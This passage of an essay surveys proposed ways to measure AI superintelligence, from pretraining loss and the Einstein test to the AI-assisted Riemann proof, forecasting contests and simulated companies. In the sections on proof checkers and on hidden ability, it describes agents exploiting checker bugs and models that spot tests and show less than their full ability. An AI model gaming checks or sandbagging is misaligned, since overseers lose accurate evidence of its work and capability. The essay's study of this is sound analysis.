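Results from inside AI companies suggest that benchmark scores overstate models' abilities. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares time horizons on real tasks at OpenAI and Google with horizons that forecasters had inferred from ECI scores. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Poor judgment seems to be part of the problem. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's less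 tidy tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so this weakness may not last.

### How well does it predict text?

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed judging AI progress by how well a language model predicts text, which requires no exam. Developers build a language model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and code. Later training, much of it *reinforcement learning*, rewards the model for solving problems and behaving well. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that prediction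 quality is the best guide to progress because later training mostly harnesses intelligence that comes from pretraining.

*Pretraining loss* measures how bad those predictions are on text that the model has not seen. For a text of N pieces, where the model gave probability pᵢ to the piece that actually came next:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives the three words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) / 3, or about 1.39, and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had split its probability equally between four words each time. A better model that gave each word in the text a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

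Pachocki published this figure for 13 OpenAI models, using a set of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than from 2022 until then. Pachocki suggests that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who also lead OpenAI, have adopted loss as a possible measure in their own call for limits on how far AI may exceed people.

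A limit of this kind can be set without reference to human performance, but a low loss cannot show that a model is superintelligent. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris and colleagues, 2022) reports that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small models of the time. Models that were not superintelligent were therefore already beating people at prediction before ChatGPT. Nobody knows which abilities will appear at which loss, either. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted where on the chart these abilities would fall.

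Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects that it misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. His evidence compares OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's own capability index. Anthropic adapted this index from Epoch AI's and added many private benchmarks, so, as the reference page *Epoch AI* notes, its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the reply, gives these figures:

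| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but o1, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than the other three models but scores 12 points below o3. A regulator who ranked the four models by loss would have put GPT-4.5 first, although it has only the third-highest score.

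According to oaoage, Kaplan also objects that a company can shift its loss figure by changing its training mix or the format of the test, and that a cap on loss might push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Because each company measures loss on its own code, outsiders can compare how fast two companies' losses are falling but not the losses themselves.

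In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue despite a cap, using 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its perplexity and release date. Between two models with the same perplexity, the one released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on average. The best open models were improving by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of that pace would have continued with perplexity frozen (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). At 6.9 points a year, models could cover the 24 points between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2 in about three and a half years without getting any better at predicting text. Ivanov doubts that his figure applies directly to the leading companies, particularly if a cap gave them a reason to put all their effort into later training.

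Pachocki's figures are still useful, because a sudden fall in loss gives good early warning, before a company has spent months on later training. But a steady loss is weak evidence that nothing has changed. By Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's chart, loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which the models became far more capable.

### Tests that leave people out

Some theorists would rather define intelligence without mentioning people at all. The best-known attempt is the Legg-Hutter score, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

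Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is any environment a computer could simulate, such as a game or a maze. V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. Simpler environments count for more, with a weight of about one in a thousand for a 10-bit program and about one in a million for a 20-bit program.

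Nobody can calculate this score, both because the list of environments is endless and because there is no general way to find K for even a single environment. To be sure that a 20-bit program is the shortest, an examiner must rule out every shorter one. Some of those run for a very long time without finishing, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually stop. The examiner can therefore find a short program but often cannot prove that it is the shortest. The length also depends on the programming language, so two examiners using different languages could weight the same environments differently.

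Even a computable version might be a poor test of superintelligence. The formula gives less weight to tasks that take longer programs to simulate, so running a hospital would count for almost nothing next to noughts and crosses. The formula also has no threshold for superintelligence. A person would have a score too, in principle, but nobody could calculate either the person's score or the machine's.

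*SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Zenil and colleagues, 2025) turns related ideas into a practical test. Examiners give a model a sequence of digits, and the model must continue it or write a program that generates it. For the sequence 0101010101, "repeat 01 five times" is a better answer than a program that prints the ten digits one by one, because it captures the pattern. Examiners can generate new sequences indefinitely, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

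The language models did badly, and newer versions were not reliably better than older ones. The authors concluded that the models' progress came mostly from memorising more data. The authors' own method, designed to find short programs for sequences, did best, which is a good reason to doubt the test. The method uses the same mathematics of short programs as the scoring, and it was demonstrated on short strings of 0s and 1s. It cannot draft a contract or diagnose an illness. A test that ranks it closer to superintelligence than a language model that can do both is measuring something much narrower than what Bostrom had in mind. The language models also date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

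### How much AI research does AI do?

Good expected machines to start an intelligence explosion by doing AI research, which is a form of intellectual work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of that research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic has published a snapshot of all three measures and plans to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor them.

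Research has an advantage over exam questions as a test of AI, because a company that hands its research to a bad researcher will soon notice. But AI can do a large share of the work without making progress much faster. Suppose researchers spend 30% of a project writing code and the rest choosing experiments and waiting for results. If AI did all the coding instantly, measuring by lines of code would put its share of the work at 100%, but the project would still take 70% as long as before, so research would be only about 1.4 times as fast.

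A more informative measure is how much faster research has become, which METR investigated at Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), AI capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and AI's own work probably explains most of the increase. Mowshowitz also quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

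Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. The public case relies heavily on Anthropic's capability index, where "twice as fast" means gaining twice as many points a year. Nobody knows whether a point near the top of the scale represents the same improvement as one lower down, so the true change in pace could be larger or smaller.

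A company could also automate all its research with systems that were no better than its staff. Ten thousand competent systems that worked day and night, each for less than a human salary, would be worth using even if the best human researcher was better than any of them. Together they might amount to a collective superintelligence at AI research and still be no good at running a school. The share of research that is automated would still suit a ban that has to take effect early, because it could approach 100% before a superintelligence existed.

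## Would discoveries beyond human reach show it, and who could check them?

A system that discovered something no person could have discovered would be more impressive than one with a record benchmark score. Sam Altman suggested roughly this marker of superintelligence in a September 2025 interview with the German newspaper *Die Welt*. He said AI might plausibly make "scientific discoveries that humans cannot make on their own" within a couple of years, and that this would "start to feel like something we could properly call superintelligence" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*).

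The hard part is showing that people cannot make a discovery. Fermat's Last Theorem went unproved for more than 350 years, and in 1990 someone might reasonably have called it beyond human reach, but Andrew Wiles proved it a few years later. A problem's age shows only that nobody has solved it yet. To show that nobody could, an examiner would have to guess what people might have achieved, as in the comparison with 20,000 physicists.

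The phrase "on their own" is also too broad, because it would count discoveries that only needed a better tool. Galileo could not have found Jupiter's moons without a telescope, but that does not make the telescope intelligent. For a discovery to count, it has to depend on the system's thinking, and not just on the system giving people better data or saving them labour.

### The Einstein test

Examiners could avoid guessing what people might discover by testing AI systems on past discoveries. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025) propose giving a system only the knowledge that existed before a great discovery, to see whether it makes the discovery too. They want ideas that were unknown before a certain date and changed human affairs after it, such as special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. They exclude penicillin, which came from a chance observation,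 and the periodic table, which they attribute to exhaustive search. They also keep to physics and mathematics, where experts can establish that two differently expressed theories are equivalent.

The test has six steps:

1. The developers describe their system and how they will train it. A committee checks the plan for anything that would favour a particular answer.
2. The committee reveals the discovery it has chosen. The developers may not tune the system for it.
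3. The committee supplies all the information available before the discovery and nothing from afterwards.
4. The developers train the system on this material, and the committee checks that they do not nudge it towards the solution.
5. The system receives questions that were open at the time. Their wording must not hint at the answer, or even imply that there is one.
6. A separate team gives the system the results of any experiments it requests, as long as people could have done them at the time and at a reasonable cost.

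The system passes if it produces a theory that is equivalent to the historical one or includes it. It fails if its final answer is wrong or it gives none.

The test would not work on today's chatbots because their training data includes text about Einstein. Developers would have to train a system from scratch, and it would be difficult to keep later knowledge out of the training data. A modern editor's footnote could reveal the answer. So could the choice of documents, since libraries are more likely to have kept and digitised papers that later turned out to matter.

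The questions can also give away part of the answer. For example, Benrimoh and colleagues suggest asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. But relativity predicts time dilation, and physicists didn't measure it until 1938, so this question reveals one of the strangest parts of the theory. It would be fairer to ask why experiments kept failing to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light. Even that would reveal which of the many puzzles of 1905 deserves attention, which Einstein had to work out for himself.

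A system might also guess correctly, and a developer who reported only the best of many runs could present a lucky guess as insight. Requiring several discoveries makes luck a much less plausible explanation. If the chance of a lucky guess were one in 20, the chance of five in a row would be one in 3.2 million. Benrimoh and colleagues would consider even one success remarkable, and five or ten extraordinary.

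A pass would show that a system had matched one of the greatest human achievements, but not that it greatly exceeded people. The test's designers claim only that it would have the potential to. They also accept that a failure would not rule a system out, because far less text existed in 1905 than modern systems learn from. A system might fail with Einstein's library and succeed with today's. They therefore want the winners to go on to a second stage, in which they learn everything now known and work on unsolved problems, to which the examiners would not have the answers.

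### An exam for humanity

12 Grams of Carbon's *Measuring ASI* proposes testing for artificial superintelligence (ASI) by having the AI system write an exam for people. The system would qualify if it had the correct answers and experts could not answer the questions, even with search engines and other AI models, but could easily understand and verify the answers once they saw them.

Any laptop can meet those conditions by multiplying two 300-digit prime numbers and asking people to recover the originals from the product. Nobody could do so with existing tools, yet anyone could check the answer by multiplying. To prevent this, the blog's author added a rule in February 2026 that the system must be able to solve its own exam without the answer key. A laptop given only the product could not recover the primes either.

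The author tried the idea on two models of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a 20-word sentence and asked people to reconstruct it from the initials of a quotation by Alan Turing, a Scrabble score and a sum of character codes. This is hard for the same reason as guessing what someone has in their pocket. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote five questions, but its answer to the first contradicted its own list of words. It also gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem it couldn't solve, which a mathematician working with Claude proved nine months later.

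Some systems that are clearly not superintelligent would still satisfy the fourth rule. A large enough quantum computer could factor the product of two 300-digit primes without the key. With a short program that printed such numbers, it would meet all four conditions, though it could do almost nothing else. The exam can show that a system has an ability people lack, but it needs questions from many subjects to show anything like superintelligence.

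### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is a strong candidate for Altman's marker. It limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many primes lie below any given number, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is always close. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate would be off by no more than about 1.1 million.

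On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. That is probably more Lean than people had ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, announced a stronger result on the Navier–Stokes problem than the one OpenAI had released in September.

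The best reason to think the Riemann proof meets Altman's marker is that people had chosen the problem in advance. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that earlier successes might have come from famous problems that happened to be easy for AI. The Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named beforehand as a warning sign. Yudkowsky adds that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a solution in 2035.

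It is less clear whether the hypothesis was beyond human reach. Mowshowitz also mentions Alessandro Masullo, who has a 940-page manuscript on a different possible proof. Masullo says it is far from ready and has a number of problems. If he or someone else fixes them without AI, that will show people could have proved the hypothesis themselves.

Claude did not work alone, either. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting to one where two ideas might combine, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A joint discovery can still satisfy Altman's wording, which requires only that people could not have made it on their own. But it makes the system's own ability harder to judge, because Claude might have found the proof alone or with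 any competent mathematician, or it might have needed Alpöge.

The proof does not meet the standard in *Measuring ASI*, because people can verify it but can't easily understand it. That standard seems too strict, since a system that correctly answers a very hard question is no less capable if its answer is long.

### Tasks with an answer key

Even if the Riemann proof meets Altman's marker, it comes from a field that suits AI unusually well. A system can attempt a proof thousands of times, and a program can check every attempt, however confidently it is written. Developers can use those checks to train the system. No existing program can check a plan for reforming a health service, and the plan's results may take years to appear.

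Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". He includes AI research in this, which is why the result alarms him. He thinks the proof is strong evidence about programming, chip design and other work with clear measures of success, but much weaker evidence about open-ended tasks, where people can't agree in advance on what counts as a good answer.

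The proof might show more than this, because Claude is not a specialised theorem prover. The same family of models also writes reports and gives advice. Finding a long proof requires choosing promising ideas, dropping bad ones and keeping track of a plan, which are also useful skills in a government department. But models have so far done worse on tasks that are harder to mark, as when METR had them design AI evaluations.

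Part of that gap might come from the marking. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim expects people to notice superhuman mathematics, because they can check a proof they could not have found. He also thinks abilities may spread from such fields into others where checking is difficult, and people might not notice them there. So when a system gets mediocre marks for an open-ended task, either its work is mediocre or the markers can't recognise how good it is. METR's result looks like mediocre work, since its staff understood the evaluations and found them lacking. As systems improve, it will become harder to tell which explanation is right.

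### Checking a proof nobody has read

A sudoku that takes an hour to solve can be checked in a minute, and the difference can be far larger in mathematics. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independently written program checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

A program can confirm that each step of a proof follows from the previous ones, but people still have to check that the steps prove the right theorem. If a term is defined wrongly, a valid proof might establish a different theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers addressed this by taking the hypothesis from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted the wording. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to that statement. Dozens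 of people compiled the code, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

The proof checkers might contain mistakes. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers in 2026. Some people worried that an AI agent faced with a hard theorem might exploit a bug instead of proving it. Breitner had seen agents do this only when asked to, but he built a checker, con-leche, to remove the risk. It comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is sound, and it too accepted the Riemann proof.

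The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that nobody can claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician can be fully certain it is correct. The doubt about correctness was reasonable when the statement came out, about three hours before the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. It is hard to defend now, because human referees make mistakes and have never had to read anything this long. Alpöge first said a written version would run to over 250,000 pages. He later called that figure a joke, and the real one is about 60,000, according to Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

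The association's complaint about understanding is stronger. Mathematicians want a proof to teach them why something is true, and at the moment they know only that it is true. This is a loss for mathematics, but it hardly affects the proof's value as evidence of ability, because an examiner does not need to follow the argument to know whether a system can prove hard theorems.

### When experts mark down the better answer

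Checking gets harder when the only standard is an expert's opinion. Manheim imagines evaluating chess programs in 1970, when the best program, Mac Hack VI, could win some tournaments but was no match for a grandmaster. Grandmasters could have graded its moves, and for decades their grades would have ranked programs well. By the late 1990s the method would have started to fail, because the moves grandmasters preferred were not always the ones that won. Ten years later, every serious engine played better than the grandmasters.

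A grandmaster who keeps losing to a chess engine can't tell whether it is slightly or enormously better, but a tournament between engines can measure the difference. Most professions have no equivalent test, so two diagnostic systems, for example, can't play a match to decide which is right about a patient.

Suppose a hospital tests a system on 1,000 scans that its best radiologists have labelled, and 20 of the scans contain an early cancer that none of them can see. A system that copies the radiologists scores 100%, and a perfect system scores 98%. In Manheim's version of this case, people would learn that the better system was right only if somebody checked a year later whether the patients with supposed false alarms had developed cancer, which he doubts anybody would do.

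Forecasts have the same delay, but somebody usually records what happened, and forecasting contests rely on this. Medical recommendations can be harder to check. If a system recommends a drug that doctors believe is dangerous for the patient, they will refuse to prescribe it. Nobody then finds out whether the drug would have helped, and the recommendation stays on the system's record as a bad one. Rules can hide ability too. Manheim counts self-driving cars as superhumanly safe because they have fewer accidents, but they must keep to the speed limit, so nobody learns whether they could drive safely at twice the speed.

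In ethics and some kinds of strategy, waiting may not help. Suppose that in 1750 an AI system had told a panel of respected Virginia planters that slavery was wrong. They would have given it a low mark, but they would also have given a low mark to a system with appalling moral views, so the marks would not have distinguished the two. A modern panel would do better on slavery, but it presumably has blind spots of its own. It also can't safely assume that a system it disagrees with is ahead of its time, since most strange moral advice is bad.

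### Looking for contradictions

An examiner who can't tell whether an answer is right may still be able to tell that two answers can't both be right. If a system gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general method. The examiner looks for a rule of this form:

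if P(x₁, x₂, …) is true, then Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …) must be true

Here the x's are questions, f gives the system's answers, P is a relation between the questions, and Q is the relation that must hold between the answers if P holds. In the football example, P is that a team can't win the tournament without surviving the group stage, and Q is that its probability of surviving the group stage is at least as high as its probability of winning. When Q fails, at least one answer is wrong, though the examiner may not know which.

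Researchers tested the consistency of Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any person. Rotating or reflecting a chess position with no pawns and no castling makes no difference to who should win. Yet Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. In another position, it gave Black a 68% chance of winning, but its estimate fell to zero after the move it recommended.

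The method also works for legal decisions, where people may never agree on the right answer. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo for bail decisions on 1,560 suspects, then asked again after making the suspects' criminal records better or worse. In 78 cases the model refused bail to the original suspect but granted it when the record was worse, which a lawyer could recognise as a mistake without a theory of bail.

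A system can contradict itself and still have superhuman ability. The chess engine Leela contradicts itself, yet it would beat every grandmaster. Consistency also doesn't show that a system is any good. A forecaster that answered 50% to every question would be useless, but it would pass Fluri and colleagues' checks on opposite questions, reworded questions and Bayes' rule, which links conditional probabilities.

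*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) presents a larger set of checks, one of which would catch the forecaster that always answers 50%. The chance that two events both happen must equal the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. This forecaster gives 50% for both events happening, but its other two answers multiply to 25%.

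Paleka and colleagues also measure how bad a contradiction is by how much money a trader could make from it. If a forecaster gives both the Republicans and the Democrats a 60% chance of winning an election, a trader can sell it a $1 bet on each party for 60 cents. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. Their actual measure uses a market whose prices move as people trade. For a pair of opposite questions it is:

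V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

where p is the forecast that something will happen and q is the forecast that it will not. V is zero when p and q add up to 100%. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give about 0.01, which is where Paleka and colleagues set the threshold for failing. Forecasts of 89% and 1% are also ten points away from 100%, but they give about 0.057. This makes sense, because the forecaster has implied both a 1% and an 11% chance that the event will not happen, and a gambler would care a great deal about the difference.

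More consistent models also tended to be more accurate. The correlation with accuracy was above 0.9 for some checks, including ones on conditional probabilities, but other checks revealed little. This is encouraging because an examiner can run the checks today on questions about 2028. But the models all date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody knows whether the correlation will hold for systems that forecast far better than people.

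It may also disappear if developers train for it. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove certain contradictions, the forecasts did better on checks for those contradictions but not on other checks, and were no more accurate. Fluri and colleagues had similarly found that instructing GPT-4 to consider each question alongside its opposite cut serious contradictions between the two answers from 10.9% to 2.9%, but contradictions between answers to reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Examiners would do better to keep some checks secret.

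### Is superintelligence mathematically undetectable?

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that no test for superintelligence could work in general, and warn that people may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived. They rely on Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of what a program computes, such as whether it ever outputs the number 7. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

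A perfect superintelligence detector could be used to find out whether any program T ever stops. Someone could build a machine that first runs T and then, if T stops, behaves like a known superintelligence. The machine would be superintelligent only if T stops, so testing it with the detector would show whether T stops. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this for every program, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

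Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, finds a gap in this argument. If T takes a million years to stop, the machine will eventually give brilliant answers, but only after a million years. Fox thinks a superintelligence must also be fast, because it has to beat people at activities like bullet chess, in which players have a minute or two for the whole game. Rice's theorem covers what a program computes, not how quickly, so it would not apply. Fox concludes that superintelligence "may well be decidable". He has not proved that it is, and he shows that some properties the theorem does not cover are also undecidable.

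Even if Alfonseca and colleagues were right, examiners could keep testing. The theorem rules out a method that is never wrong about any possible program, but examiners usually have one particular system to test and can accept a small chance of error. Medical exams are useful in the same way, though they can't prove that a student will treat every possible patient correctly. If a system would fail 1% of a large collection of tasks, it has only about a 5% chance of passing 300 of them picked at random. An examiner who sees 300 passes can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%.

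That calculation assumes that the system behaves the same in the exam as elsewhere. A model that recognises a test may not show its full ability, perhaps because its training has rewarded it for appearing less capable or because a high score would lead to restrictions. It might also take more care than in ordinary work, and the exam would then overstate its reliability. Examiners can make tests look more like ordinary work, or study records of real work instead, but a more capable model will probably be better at spotting the difference.

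Hidden ability weakens the evidence from failures much more than the evidence from discoveries, because a system can pretend that it can't prove a theorem but can't fake a valid proof. A poor result should therefore give little reassurance to a regulator who wants early warning of superintelligence, especially if the model could have predicted what a good result would lead to.

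## Would governing or managing better than any person show it?

Three months after suggesting that scientific discoveries might mark superintelligence, Sam Altman offered a "candidate definition" based on jobs. In *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win* (Kantrowitz, 2025), a December interview for the Big Technology podcast, he said a system would be superintelligent when it could do a better job as US president, chief executive of a major company or head of a very large laboratory "than any person can even with the assistance of AI" (quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*).

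These jobs require a wide range of abilities, so a system that did one of them better than anyone would be hard to dismiss as narrow. But Altman joined the three with "or". Taken literally, his wording would include a system that ran laboratories better than anyone but would make a bad president. Requiring all three would be closer to Bostrom's definition.

It is also hard to show that a system governs better than any person could, because only 45 people have been US president and the person who would do the job best may never have stood for office. Presidents also rely on advisers and civil servants, so a fair test would give the system the same support and measure only how much difference the leader makes.

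Altman later put the idea differently, telling a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that superintelligence would "at some point on its development curve" run a major company better than any executive, "certainly me" (Angelo, 2026). In this version, a system could be superintelligent for some time before it was ready to run OpenAI, so failing the test would not rule out superintelligence.

### Which parts of the job can be tested?

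In October 2025, Sam Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen "shame on me" if OpenAI is not the first big company with an AI chief executive (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler). Cowen objected that a chief executive's public role matters more and more. Altman replied that he could keep that role while the AI made the decisions. He expected AI to become good at most decisions fairly soon, but thought society might take much longer to get comfortable with it, because people trust other people far more than AI, "even if that's irrational".

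Examiners could divide the job of a president or chief executive further, into forecasting events, allocating money and staff, choosing policies, managing people, and answering to an electorate or a board. Forecasting is the easiest to test separately, because a system can make predictions without power. Examiners can test allocation in a simulated company. Testing how well a system manages people requires real staff, who can turn up late or resign, but a small shop is enough. Choosing policies is harder to test, because the results depend on what a whole country does next.

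Answerability comes with holding office, so nobody can test it separately. A president is answerable because voters can remove them for their actions. The board in a business game can end the game, but the player has no real power to lose.

### Forecasting

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments that compare AI bots with professional forecasters. In spring 2026 the bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of them, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. It then compared the professionals' combined forecasts with the combined forecasts of the ten bots that had done best on the other questions.

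*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score in each tournament that included professionals. Zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
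| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots would score −20 on a yes-or-no question if they gave the correct answer a 50% probability and the professionals gave it 61%. By summer 2026 the difference was so small that chance could easily explain it. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in spring.

Other contests have had similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with people who have outstanding forecasting records. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports that bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August 2026. The contest is open to people and machines. AI systems finished first and second when it ended in September, AFP (2026) reported in *Start-ups are betting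 on AI to predict the future*.

Matching the best human forecasters is remarkable, but it is not a large lead, and some questions leave little room for one, as spelling tests do. If an event has a 50% chance, the best possible forecast is 50%, and a good human forecaster might already say 55%.

Presidents also need a different kind of forecast, of what would happen under each policy they could choose, but they see only the results of the one they pick. Central banks, for example, tend to cut interest rates when they see a recession coming. A forecaster should therefore predict weak growth in the year after a cut, and will often be right, even if the cut makes growth stronger than it would have been. A system could win every Metaculus tournament by learning patterns like this and still wrongly advise the bank that cutting rates causes recessions.

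### Simulated companies

In 2024 researchers at the University of Cambridge compared GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, with people in a game where players acted as chief executive of a car company. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) reports that 344 people took part and that the game used real data on prices, sales and disruptions such as COVID-19. Each round represented a financial year and offered over 500,000 combinations of decisions. Players had to make the company as valuable as they could and avoid dismissal by a virtual board (The Lowdown Blog, 2024).

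GPT-4o did better than the people on most measures, but the board dismissed it sooner, according to TechSpot. It coped badly with sudden shocks, as did the human executives. Mwanaspoti's *Can generative AI replace your CEO?* notes that the board also dismissed the executives faster than the students.

The researchers compared GPT-4o with only four of the 344 people, the two best students and two executives. That is far too few to show how it would compare with executives in general. GPT-4o also earned more but kept its job for less time, so whether it did better depends on how much the owners care about avoiding a crisis.

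In a later study, *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) had 34 models play a business-school game and compared their results with the first attempts of 249 MBA students. The player runs a battery manufacturer for up to eight years and divides its research budget between two technologies. The established one brings in about 80% of revenue at the start, but its sales fall around the fourth year. The new one needs several years of investment before it pays off, and can then grow very quickly.

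OpenAI's o3-mini, a fairly small reasoning model from early 2025, did best and beat the students' average. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 came out later and were stronger on most other benchmarks, but they scored below the students. They tended to make large profits from the established battery and neglect the new one. They also tended to be fired earlier, usually a sign of missed sales forecasts or repeated losses. They still neglected the new battery in an easier version of the game where players couldn't be fired.

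The ranking depends on how Allen and McDonald combine the results. They score each player from 0 to 1 on total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology, then average the three scores. Suppose a cautious player scores 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, and a more adventurous one scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. The adventurous player wins by 0.57 to 0.43. If profit counted for 70% and the other two for 15% each, the cautious player would win by 0.69 to 0.53. Players are not told which result matters most, and Allen and McDonald warn readers not to rely on the combined score alone.

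Some evaluators grade a board's discussion instead of the results of its decisions. INSEAD, a business school, describes an experiment in which evaluators rated a simulated board of AI agents well above human boards that discussed the same case. The AI board used evidence better and lost focus less often. But a board can use evidence well and still buy the wrong company, so grading only the discussion doesn't show whether its decisions were good.

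### Real shops and cafés

Business games leave out suppliers who deliver late and customers who lie. Anthropic has tested Claude against both by having it run a small shop in its San Francisco office. In the first trial the shopkeeper, Claudius, lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second trial with newer models, better records and a rule that Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The shop then rarely had a losing week, and the business opened vending machines in New York and London.

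Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss, Seymour Cash, whose duties included stopping it from giving so much away. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds also tripled, and each one costs the shop the full price, whereas a discount costs only part of it. Anthropic therefore suspects that the business improved in spite of Cash. Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses, and the same could be true of an AI president and a cabinet of its copies.

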